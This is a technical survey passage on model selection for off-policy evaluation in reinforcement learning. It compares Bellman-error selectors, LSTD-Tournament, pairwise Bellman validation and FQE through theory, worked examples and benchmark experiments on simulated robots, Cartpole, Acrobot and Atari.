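Effective sample size, a common summary of coverage, is (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w on the logged transitions. If the weights are density ratios, it is about n/C, where C is the average density ratio in the coverage bound. With trajectory weights, it can become very small over a long episode even when C is small, as in the process with one state and two actions.

The effective sample size calculation covers only pairs in the log. In the log without A, two thirds of the transitions start in s0 and a third in B, and the correct density ratios are 0.15 and 0.135. Because these ratios are nearly equal, the effective sample size is 99.8% of the actual one, even though the data do not bound the estimated return.

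Actions that the behaviour policy never takes in some states are worth looking for separately. If a hospital's protocol forbids a drug for patients with kidney failure, more data from that hospital won't show what the drug does to them, and evaluating a target policy that prescribes it to them requires further assumptions. The people who made the decisions are a better source for such rules than a fitted model of the behaviour policy, which usually gives even forbidden actions a small probability.

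The evaluator can also pair each logged next state with the action the target policy would choose there, then look for similar state-action pairs in the log. This would reveal the missing transitions from A. In a large state space, though, the result depends on how similarity is defined, and that definition is again an assumption about the function to be learned.

Disagreement among the candidates is another warning sign. If several have scores near zero but give very different returns, as Q1 and (9, 20, 0) do here, an evaluator can't choose between them from the log alone. Agreement is less informative, because candidates trained by the same method on the same log may all have the same guessed values where data is missing. After noticing that episodes enter A and never leave it, an evaluator still needs new data from A, or outside knowledge of its reward, to tell whether the return is 4.5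 or 9.

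## What happens when no candidate is correct

To simplify the theory, Liu, Zhao and colleagues assume in their guarantee for LSTD-Tournament that the true Q-function, Q^π, is among the candidates. Real candidates come from finite logs and imperfect function classes, so none of them will equal Q^π. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, observe that this assumption, called realizability, rarely holds in practice and that nobody usually knows how badly it fails. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much worse the selected candidate can be than the best one.

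### The running example without Q1

If we remove Q1 from the running example, we must choose between Q2 and Q3. At s0, A and B, Q2 has values of 3.6, 7 and 1, and Q3 has values of 6.5, 12 and 2. The true values are 4.5, 10 and 0. We again assume unlimited data.

The comparison below includes pairwise Bellman validation, a tournament by van der Laan and colleagues that uses the differences between candidates as critics. If Qⱼ is close to the truth, the difference Qᵢ − Qⱼ is close to the value error of Qᵢ. With δᵢ for the TD error of Qᵢ, the score is

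score(Qᵢ) = max over j of { |E_μ[(Qᵢ − Qⱼ) · δᵢ]| − ¼ · |E_μ[(Qᵢ − Qⱼ) · (δᵢ − δⱼ)]| }.

The subtracted term is a penalty that stops a very inaccurate Qⱼ from inflating the score of a good candidate. The zero function also serves as a Qⱼ, but the selector cannot return it.

| | Q2 | Q3 | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selector's score** | | | |
| Mean squared Bellman error | 2.5 | 2.02 | Q3 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 8.5 | 7.65 | Q3 |
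| Pairwise Bellman validation | 1.88 | 1.59 | Q3 |
| Constant critic | 0.5 | 1.1 | Q2 |
| Mean squared TD error | 6.15 | 12.15 | Q2 |
| **Actual error** | | | |
| Error at s0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | Q2 |
| Root mean squared value error | 1.70 | 2.0 | Q2 |
| Largest value error | 3 | 2 | Q3 |

Both tournaments choose Q3, as the exact Bellman error did earlier. How bad this choice is depends on which error matters. Q3's error at s0 is more than twice Q2's, but its root mean squared value error is only 17% higher, and its largest value error is lower because Q2's value at A is 3 too low.

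The two selectors that choose Q2 aren't better in general. The constant critic succeeds only because this log comes from the target policy, and squared TD error has the same bias that made it rank Q2 above Q1.

### What an oracle inequality guarantees

An oracle that knew Q^π would pick the candidate with the smallest error. An oracle inequality compares the selector with this oracle:

error of the selected candidate ≤ α × error of the best candidate + statistical error.

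The statistical error shrinks as the log grows, but the approximation factor α does not. If α is 10 and the best candidate is wrong by 0.5, the selected one may be wrong by 5 even with unlimited data. If the best candidate is exactly right, the error that α multiplies is zero, so guarantees that assume realizability can leave this term out. In ordinary regression, α can be 1 or very close to it.

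The factor for a given choice can depend on how the error is measured. Choosing Q3 over Q2 gives a factor of 2.2 for the error at s0, 1.17 for the root mean squared value error and 1 for the largest error.

The guaranteed factors are much larger. At γ = 0.99, the bound derived earlier for the exact Bellman error allows the error in the return to be up to 199 times the best candidate's largest value error, even when the log matches the target policy's occupancy. For pairwise Bellman validation, van der Laan and colleagues prove a factor of about 29 at the same γ, if one step of the target policy leaves the data distribution unchanged. Their factor compares root mean squared value errors, so the two figures measure slightly different things. Van der Laan and colleagues also prove an oracle inequality for the basic version of LSTD-Tournament, but it still requires well-conditioned matrices.

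### The best factor any method can achieve

A large factor could come from a poor method or from the problem itself. To separate the two, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári assume unlimited data and look for the lowest factor any method can guarantee. They let the learner return any weighted sum of given features and compare its choice with the best such sum. The lowest factor depends on whether the log includes every state and whether the learner can tell the states apart.

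| What the log shows | Best factor, root mean squared error | Best factor, largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Every state, identified individually | 1 | 1 |
| Every state, seen only through its features | about √(1 + (γM/σ)²) | 2/(1 − γ) |
| Only some states | about √(1 + (γM/σ)²) | about 1 + (1 + γ)/σ_min |

"About" means up to a constant, when the factors are large. M is the most that a function can grow when we replace each value with the expected next value and then fit the result with the features. M tends to be large when common states lead to rare ones. As before, σ_min is the smallest singular value of the LSTD matrix, and σ is the same quantity after rescaling the features to a standard size.

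The entry 2/(1 − γ) comes from a pair of processes that can also be used as a selection problem. In one process, the first state gives a reward of 1 and leads to a second state, which gives a reward of 0 forever. In the other, both states give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Suppose 90% of the log comes from the first state and the features do not distinguish the two states. Both processes then produce the same data, with a reward of 1 in 90% of transitions.

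Suppose γ = 0.9, and one candidate equals 0.5 everywhere while the other equals 9 everywhere. In the second process, 9 is exactly right, so a method that chose 0.5 would have an infinite factor. In the first process, the true values are 1 and 0. The candidate 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 and the candidate 9 is wrong by as much as 9, so choosing 9 gives a factor of 18. As the first state's share of the log approaches 100%, a similar pair of candidates gives a factor approaching 2/(1 − γ), or 20.

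When states are missing from the log, the factor can be infinite, which means that some available function has no error but no method can reliably find it. This happens when logged states lead to states without data, as in the log without A. It can also happen when the LSTD matrix is singular, even if M is finite. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári construct a process with five states, two of them missing from the log. Changing the unseen rewards at those two states changes the true value function by a multiple of the only feature, so infinitely many multiples of the feature fit the data equally well. In such a process, a singular matrix means that every method fails, not only LSTDQ.

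These factors apply to linear classes. Only the first row of the table carries over directly to a finite list, because with unlimited data on every state, an evaluator can compute Q^π itself and pick the nearest candidate by any measure of error. In the running example, averaging rewards and next values gives 4.5, 10 and 0, so the evaluator would pick Q2 for its accuracy at s0. Computing Q^π this way requires many visits to every state. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári cite a 2020 result by Mou and colleagues that when the log is much smaller than the number of states, no method can do better than LSTD, the version of LSTDQ for state values. This holds even with data from the target policy, where the best factor with unlimited data is 1.

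A linear class has an advantage over a list because it can combine candidates. With Q2 and Q3 as features, LSTDQ returns 4.84 × Q2 − 1.97 × Q3, whose values are about 4.64, 10.28 and 0.91. Its root mean squared value error is 0.48, which is far below either candidate's and 1.35 times that of the best possible combination. But the weights are unstable because the candidates are nearly multiples of each other. On the log where 60 of 100 episodes went through A, the weights are −0.02 and 0.87.

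### Functions on the wrong scale

Misspecification can also mislead a selector that is choosing a policy. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues compare the scaled function from earlier, 100 times the optimal Q-function Q⋆, with a candidate equal to Q⋆ plus some random noise. Since Q⋆ satisfies its own Bellman equation, the Bellman error of the scaled function is

100Q⋆ − (R + 100 · (Q⋆ − R)) = 99R,

or 99 times the expected reward.

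Suppose a state offers two actions that end the process, with rewards of 5 and 4. The scaled function values them at 500 and 400, so its greedy policy correctly takes the first, but its Bellman errors are 495 and 396. A noisy candidate values them at 4.4 and 4.6, so its errors are only −0.6 and 0.6. The selector therefore returns the noisy candidate, and would still do so with more data, even though that candidate's greedy policy takes the worse action.

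In their guarantee for policy selection, the loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

2H · √(C · (ε_sub + ε_est)),

where H is the number of steps, C bounds the density ratio, ε_sub is the lowest mean squared Bellman error among the candidates, and ε_est is the error in estimating it. Only ε_est shrinks with more data. Adding Q⋆ to the list would make ε_sub zero, but anyone who had Q⋆ wouldn't need a selector. FQE avoids this particular problem because it evaluates each candidate's policy, which depends only on the order of the action values. It then depends on its own function class instead.

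Selecting by Bellman error can also favour functions that are too small. A function close to zero everywhere has a Bellman error close to −R, which in many tasks is zero at most steps. Consider a chain of 100 states, visited in order, with a reward of 1 on leaving the last state and γ = 0.99. The true value rises from 0.37 at the start to 1 at the end, so the zero function is wrong by at least 0.37 in every state, though its mean squared Bellman error is 0.01. Another candidate is wrong by only 0.1 in every state, but the sign of its error alternates, so its Bellman errors are about 0.2 in size, with a mean square of 0.039. The selector therefore chooses the zero function. LSTD-Tournament also chooses it, with scores of about 0.01 for the zero function and 0.02 for the better candidate. This happens even with complete coverage and no randomness. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues suspect a bias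 of this kind in their Breakout experiment, where their selector tended to choose functions from early in training.

### Does a longer list help?

The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. In van der Laan and colleagues' bound, the number of transitions needed grows with log(12m/p), where m is the number of candidates and p is the allowed probability of failure. At 95% confidence, going from 15 candidates to 1,500 requires only 56% more data for the same statistical error. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues consider this growth negligible for ordinary tuning, though they note that a very large set may need a complexity penalty. Computation can be a greater obstacle, because a tournament among 1,500 candidates has more than a million pairs.

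Adding candidates may lower the error of the best one, which is the error that the approximation factor multiplies. In the running example, any new candidate within 0.93 of the true value in every state would have a mean squared Bellman error below 2.02, so it would beat Q3.

A longer list can also make the result worse. With Q2 alone, the return is off by 0.9, and adding Q3 raises the error to 2.0. The oracle inequality still holds because its bound allows for such mistakes. Each added candidate could be a wrong function with a low Bellman error, such as one that is too high by about the same amount everywhere. Running one algorithm with hundreds of settings may add many functions with the same bias and none that is accurate, so it seems better to vary the methods and function classes as well.

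Each candidate added to a tournament also serves as a critic. A new critic may reveal errors that the existing ones miss, but a very inaccurate one can raise the score of a good candidate. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, without their penalty, the selected candidate's error can be any multiple of the best candidate's, even with four states and four candidates.

### Can the evaluator tell?

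The true Q-function has zero Bellman error, so a score clearly above zero for every candidate shows that none is exactly correct. In the running example without Q1, the LSTD-Tournament scores are 8.5 for Q2 and 7.65 for Q3. With 100 episodes, the standard errors of the corresponding averages are about 1.8 and 1.0, so both candidates are clearly wrong. But with a long enough log, the test would reject any learned candidate, even one accurate enough to use, so the size of the violation is more informative than the rejection.

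A large Bellman error also implies a minimum value error, as the earlier bounds on the largest errors showed. For averages over the log, van der Laan and colleagues' analysis gives

root mean squared value error ≥ root mean squared Bellman error / (1 + γ√C₁),

where C₁ bounds how much more often a state and action occur one step later, under the target policy, than in the log. Here C₁ is 1, so the value error is at least 0.83 for Q2 and 0.75 for Q3. The actual errors are 1.70 and 2.0, so these bounds correctly warn that both candidates are inaccurate but do not rank them. With an estimated Bellman error, the evaluator should also check that a poor second regression isn't inflating it.

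If no candidate has a clearly lower score than the zero function, the list probably needs better candidates. In the chain, this comparison would show that the zero function's selection was not evidence of its accuracy.

A small Bellman error is reassuring only if the log covers what the target policy would do, and the log without A doesn't. Even with good coverage, the error must be very small. At γ = 0.99 with an average density ratio of 4, the coverage bound guarantees that the estimated return is within 1 of the true return only if the root mean squared Bellman error is below 0.005. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues point out that an evaluator often cannot verify from logged data that the list contains a nearly optimal function, so they consider FQE the more robust way to choose among policies, even though it is hard to tune.

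## How the selectors compare in experiments

The guarantees for these selectors are too loose to show which one will do best on an ordinary log, so researchers compare them in simulators, where they can compute the true values and grade each choice. Earlier studies often trained the candidate value functions with FQE. In preliminary work by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, FQE often diverged on policies from one popular learning algorithm. Even when training succeeds, the experimenter can't choose in advance how wrong the resulting function will be.

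### Candidates from altered simulators

Liu, Zhao and colleagues instead make candidates by changing the physics of a simulator. They pick one simulator as the true environment and collect the log there. Each candidate is the target policy's Q-function in one of the simulators, which may have stronger gravity than the true one, for example. The true simulator gives the correct candidate, and simulators close to it usually give accurate ones. The experimenter can therefore control how far apart the candidates are and whether the correct one is among them.

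Computing the candidates' values requires no training. A selector uses a candidate's values only at each logged state and action and at each next state, so a log of n transitions needs 2n numbers per candidate. Each number is the average discounted return from 128 runs of the target policy in the candidate's simulator, starting from the logged state and lasting up to 1,024 steps. With 15 candidates and 3,200 transitions, this takes about 12 million runs for each target policy. Once the values are saved, testing another selector or a subset of the candidates takes very little computation.

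The experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One set of 15 simulators varied gravity from −51 to −9 (on Earth it is about −9.8). The other kept gravity at −30 and varied the strength of a random force on the robot from 10 to 100. In each set, the first, middle and last simulators each served as the true environment. With ten target policies from one training run, this gives 60 settings. The behaviour policy came from the same run, with random noise added to 30% of its actions, so the logged behaviour was fairly close to what the target policies would do.

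### Results with a correct candidate on the list

LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable selector in these settings. Other selectors sometimes beat it in one environment but failed badly in another. Choosing the simulator whose next states were closest to the logged ones worked poorly when the noise was high, as its bias would suggest. BVFT mostly matched squared TD error.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the selectors that use the simulators themselves on shorter lists of five to limit the computation. Two of these three selectors were the regression scores described earlier, and the third estimates the average absolute Bellman error. Each of its critics uses one simulator and equals +1 where a candidate's value is above its image in that simulator and −1 where it is below. If that simulator is the true one, multiplying by the critic makes the negative Bellman errors positive, so they can't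 cancel the others. For Q2 in the running example, the errors of −3 and 1 become 3 and 1, and the absolute value of the average rises from 0.5 to 1.

These selectors mostly avoided the failures of next-state distance in noisy environments. LSTD-Tournament was still more robust and generally more accurate, which surprised Liu, Zhao and colleagues because the other selectors use more information and the true simulator was among the candidates. Simulation noise may partly explain the result, because the regression scores square it, while LSTD-Tournament mostly averages it out.

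### Gaps, misspecification and mixed logs

One experiment also used the saved values to test how the choice of candidates affects the result. The true environment had the middle noise level, and the three candidates were the correct one and one on each side, between one and seven steps away. The error was largest at intermediate distances. When the candidates are very close, even a wrong choice gives nearly the right return, so near-duplicates on a list do little harm by themselves. When the candidates are far apart, the wrong ones are easy to reject.

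In another experiment, the true environment had the lowest noise level. Each list held five neighbouring simulators. The first list began with the true one, and each later list began one step further away. As the lists moved away, the error grew at a similar rate for every selector, so none was clearly better at handling a list without the correct candidate.

A third experiment mixed data from the target policy with data from a policy trained with a different network in a very different simulator. Most selectors did better as the target policy's share of the data increased. When all the data came from policies of the second kind, no selector did well everywhere. Next-state distance did well when gravity varied but failed when noise varied, and LSTD-Tournament did worse than a random choice in one of the gravity environments.

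Liu, Zhao and colleagues estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling each log, so their confidence intervals leave out the variation between separately collected logs.

### The same candidates with a newer tournament

Van der Laan and colleagues reran the Hopper comparison with the same logs and saved values, and added pairwise Bellman validation, the tournament that uses differences between candidates as critics. They also tested a version that weights each transition by an estimate of the density ratio d^π/μ, so that errors count more where the target policy goes. They raised these weights to the power 1/5 to make them less extreme. The table gives the average absolute error in the selected candidate's estimate of the return, with the number of settings in brackets.

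| Selector | Main Hopper (60) | Hopper, poor coverage (60) | Hopper, five simulators (36) | DeepOPE (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| Weighted version | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, basic | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

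The Hopper errors are in units of discounted return. On the main settings, selecting by squared TD error gave nearly four times the error of pairwise validation. The five selectors ranked in the same order when errors were measured at individual starting states, where overestimates can't offset underestimates.

The differences between the tournaments are less certain. On the main settings, pairwise validation's error was 0.69 lower than basic LSTD-Tournament's, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.15. It was 1.32 lower than the normalised version's, but the interval ran from 0.05 to 3.52. With poor coverage, pairwise validation's error tripled, and the interval for its advantage over basic LSTD-Tournament included zero.

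Normalising the critics, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues did in their main experiments, reduced LSTD-Tournament's error with five simulators but increased it with 15.

### Learned candidates on a public benchmark

The last column of the table reports a harder test, because the candidates are learned functions instead of simulator-based ones. The test uses DeepOPE, a public benchmark with 11 target policies for each of four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Van der Laan and colleagues paired every policy with five public logs for its robot, collected by policies ranging from random to expert. For each of the 220 resulting settings, they trained 60 candidates with FQE, using four network designs, three learning rates and five training lengths.

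Each error is divided by the range of true values across the robot's 11 policies, so an error of 0.6 is 60% of the gap between the best policy and the worst. Someone who knew this range and always guessed its midpoint would never be wrong by more than 0.5, and every selector's average error is higher than that. An evaluator wouldn't normally know the range, but the comparison shows that these estimates would be little use for telling the policies apart.

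The tables don't include the error of a random choice or of the best candidate, so it is unclear whether the selectors chose badly or had only poor candidates to choose from. Sampling noise in the selection data can't be the main problem, because the errors changed very little with 16 times as many transitions. With 51,200 transitions, they were 0.601 for pairwise validation, 0.582 for basic LSTD-Tournament and 0.744 for squared TD error.

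Squared TD error did worse than every tournament, even though it is close to the true squared Bellman error in these experiments. The robot simulators are deterministic, and when the target policy was random, van der Laan and colleagues averaged each candidate's next value over eight actions, which removed most of the remaining noise. The noise term therefore can't explain much of the gap. A more likely cause is that the squared Bellman error is a poor guide to the value error.

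### Logs that include every target policy

Van der Laan and colleagues then collected new logs in which one of the 11 policies, picked at random, controlled each whole trajectory, so each target policy produced about one trajectory in 11. On the same four robots, pairwise validation's error fell from about 0.60 to 0.09. Better coverage may have improved both the data used to train FQE and the data the selector used to choose.

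They repeated the selection on a fresh sample of 51,200 transitions per robot. The error was 0.082 for pairwise validation, 0.079 for the weighted version, 0.098 for basic LSTD-Tournament and 0.103 for the normalised version. These errors are small enough to tell good policies from bad ones, though perhaps not to tell two similar policies apart.

A parallel experiment reused the Hopper simulators with varied gravity and noise. The log again included data from every target policy, but the 60 candidates came from FQE.

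| Selector | Error with 3,200 transitions | Error with 51,200 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 16.61 | 16.73 |
| Weighted version | 12.85 | 11.92 |
| LSTD-Tournament, basic | 16.05 | 16.87 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 14.55 | 14.64 |
| Squared TD error | 99.01 | 98.16 |

Pairwise validation's error is more than nine times as large here as in the main Hopper settings, where it was 1.78, even though the log now includes data from the target policy. The main change is that the earlier candidate lists always contained the correct Q-function, while lists of FQE results almost certainly don't. The source of the candidates affected the estimate's accuracy much more than the choice of tournament did.

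Squared TD error did far worse than the tournaments, perhaps because the list included FQE functions from early in training. FQE starts near zero, and each round adds roughly one more step of future reward. At γ = 0.99, if the reward is the same at every step, 50 exact rounds reach only about 40% of the full value, while the 800 rounds of the longest runs are enough to reach almost all of it. The low values of early functions vary less between possible next states, so noise adds less to their squared TD errors.

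The order of the tournaments also changed. Normalised LSTD-Tournament was the least accurate of them on the main Hopper settings, but here only the weighted version beat it. With 3,200 transitions, the weighted version led ordinary pairwise validation by 3.77, but the interval for that difference ran from a deficit of 1.04 to a lead of 11.16.

### What the penalty, the zero function and the weights contribute

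Removing the penalty from pairwise validation's score raised its error from 1.78 to 2.15 on the main Hopper settings and from 1.25 to 1.90 with five simulators. But it lowered the error slightly on DeepOPE, from 0.599 to 0.589, and from 16.61 to 15.60 in the Hopper experiment with FQE candidates. The penalty prevents arbitrarily bad choices in theory, but its effect on these lists was modest.

Leaving out the comparison with the zero function made little difference except on Hopper with poor coverage, where it raised pairwise validation's error from 5.26 to 6.33. Basic LSTD-Tournament had an error of 6.50 there, so most of pairwise validation's advantage in that setting came from the comparison with the zero function.

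In most groups of settings, reduced weights worked better than full-strength ones. On the main Hopper settings, the error was 5.50 with full-strength weights, 2.31 with reduced weights and 1.78 with no weights. Density ratios can be very large for a few transitions, which then dominate the average. On the public DeepOPE logs, though, full-strength weights gave a slightly lower error (0.580) than reduced weights (0.598) or no weights (0.599).

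More accurate ratios didn't reliably lead to better choices. Van der Laan and colleagues compared two methods for choosing among estimated ratios in a test where they knew the true ones. The method that was more accurate there gave a higher error on the main Hopper settings, 2.31 compared with 1.90. The weighted version also needs more data because it fits its ratios on separate samples.

### Choosing policies in Cartpole and Acrobot

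Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues compared methods that use a second regression to choose a policy. They measured regret, the gap in return between the best candidate policy and the selected one, divided by the gap between the best and the worst. Regret ranges from 0 for the best choice to 1 for the worst.

The first experiments used Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, and Acrobot, where a two-part arm swings itself up. Each task also had a version that sometimes repeated the previous action at random. The candidates came from conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps its value estimates low for actions outside the log. The logs ranged from about ten episodes to a thousand.

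With enough data, all the Bellman methods reached about the same regret, but Identifiable Bellman Error Selection needed fewer episodes than Supervised Bellman Validation. An otherwise identical variant that predicted the Bellman image also needed more episodes, so the advantage comes at least partly from predicting the TD error directly. BVFT's results were almost identical to those of squared TD error in three of the four tasks, probably because its groups were very small.

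The experiments also tested whether validation chose a suitable regression network for each candidate from networks with 32, 64, 128 or 256 hidden units. In the random tasks, always using 32 units led to poor choices of value function even on large logs. Always using 256 worked on large logs but needed more data than choosing the size by validation.

How Identifiable Bellman Error Selection compared with FQE depended on the log. One kind of log covered what all the candidate policies would do, and the other also included episodes from a nearly optimal policy. FQE did very well with large logs that had good, varied coverage. Identifiable Bellman Error Selection did better when the log included the nearly optimal episodes, especially in Cartpole, which fits the method's extra coverage requirement. It also often did better than FQE on small logs.

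### Combining FQE with a Bellman check

When FQE chose badly, it was usually because it had greatly overestimated one policy and so ranked it first, even if it had ranked most of the others well. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues therefore used FQE to choose the ten most promising policies, then picked the one whose value function had the lowest estimated Bellman error.

The Bellman check can reject a policy that FQE overestimates, and FQE can remove a poor policy whose value function has a low Bellman error. On Cartpole and Acrobot, combining the two methods worked consistently well, and better overall than using either alone. These were small tasks with good coverage, where the ten policies that FQE ranked highest usually included a good one.

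### Why Atari remained difficult

The combination did not carry over to the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues took a million transitions per game from a public log of a learning agent's play. They used half to train policies and half to choose among them. For each game, they made two lists of policies, one from the first half of training and one from the second.

Choosing at random gave an average regret of 0.70 on the early Seaquest list and 0.65 on the late one, and 0.40 and 0.62 on the corresponding Breakout lists. Over five runs, none of FQE, Identifiable Bellman Error Selection and the combination consistently beat random choice.

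FQE's results varied widely from run to run on this log, which came from an agent's own learning and included no exploration designed to cover what the candidate policies would do. The Bellman method needs a candidate value function close to optimal, and the early lists probably had none. The combination can fail if FQE's first ten policies include no good one or if the final choice among them is bad.

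On the early Breakout list, the Bellman method tended to choose functions trained only briefly. Their values were small, so they probably benefited from the same bias as the zero function in the chain of 100 states. The method did better on the late list, which was more likely to contain a nearly optimal function.

The 2023 Atari study by Zitovsky and colleagues got much better results on the same two games with a similar criterion, but it used more data, a larger regression network and some stronger candidates. The worse Atari results therefore show what can happen with less data and a weaker set of candidates, not that Bellman criteria always fail on these games.

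### Comparisons that are still missing

It is still unknown whether a well-tuned second regression would beat a tournament at choosing among FQE results for one policy. On learned candidates, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues tested regressions but not LSTD-Tournament, and van der Laan and colleagues tested tournaments but not the second regression. Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, but only with five simulators that also supplied the regression class.

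The studies also disagree about how much the noise in squared TD error matters. Squared TD error was among the worst choices on noisy Hopper, but on Cartpole and Acrobot with repeated actions it caught up with the other Bellman methods when the log was large. Occasionally repeating an action may not add enough noise to change the ranking. Regret is also a less strict measure, since a function with inaccurate values can still have the best policy.

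Each list of candidates came from a single source, either altered simulators or one learning algorithm with different settings. An evaluator might instead have to compare Q-functions from FQE, a learned model and a minimax method. These may have different kinds of error, which would make them harder to compare by their Bellman errors than candidates with the same kind of error.

Unlike hospital records, the robot data also include everything that determines the next state, apart from random noise. Doctors may act on a patient's appearance or an unrecorded conversation, and a function can then satisfy the Bellman equation on the recorded data while being wrong about the effect of a treatment. The experiments vary the robot, gravity and noise level, but none of these variations tests for this problem. A better test would be to choose a value function from old records, run the target policy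 on new cases where that is safe, and compare the predicted return with the actual one.
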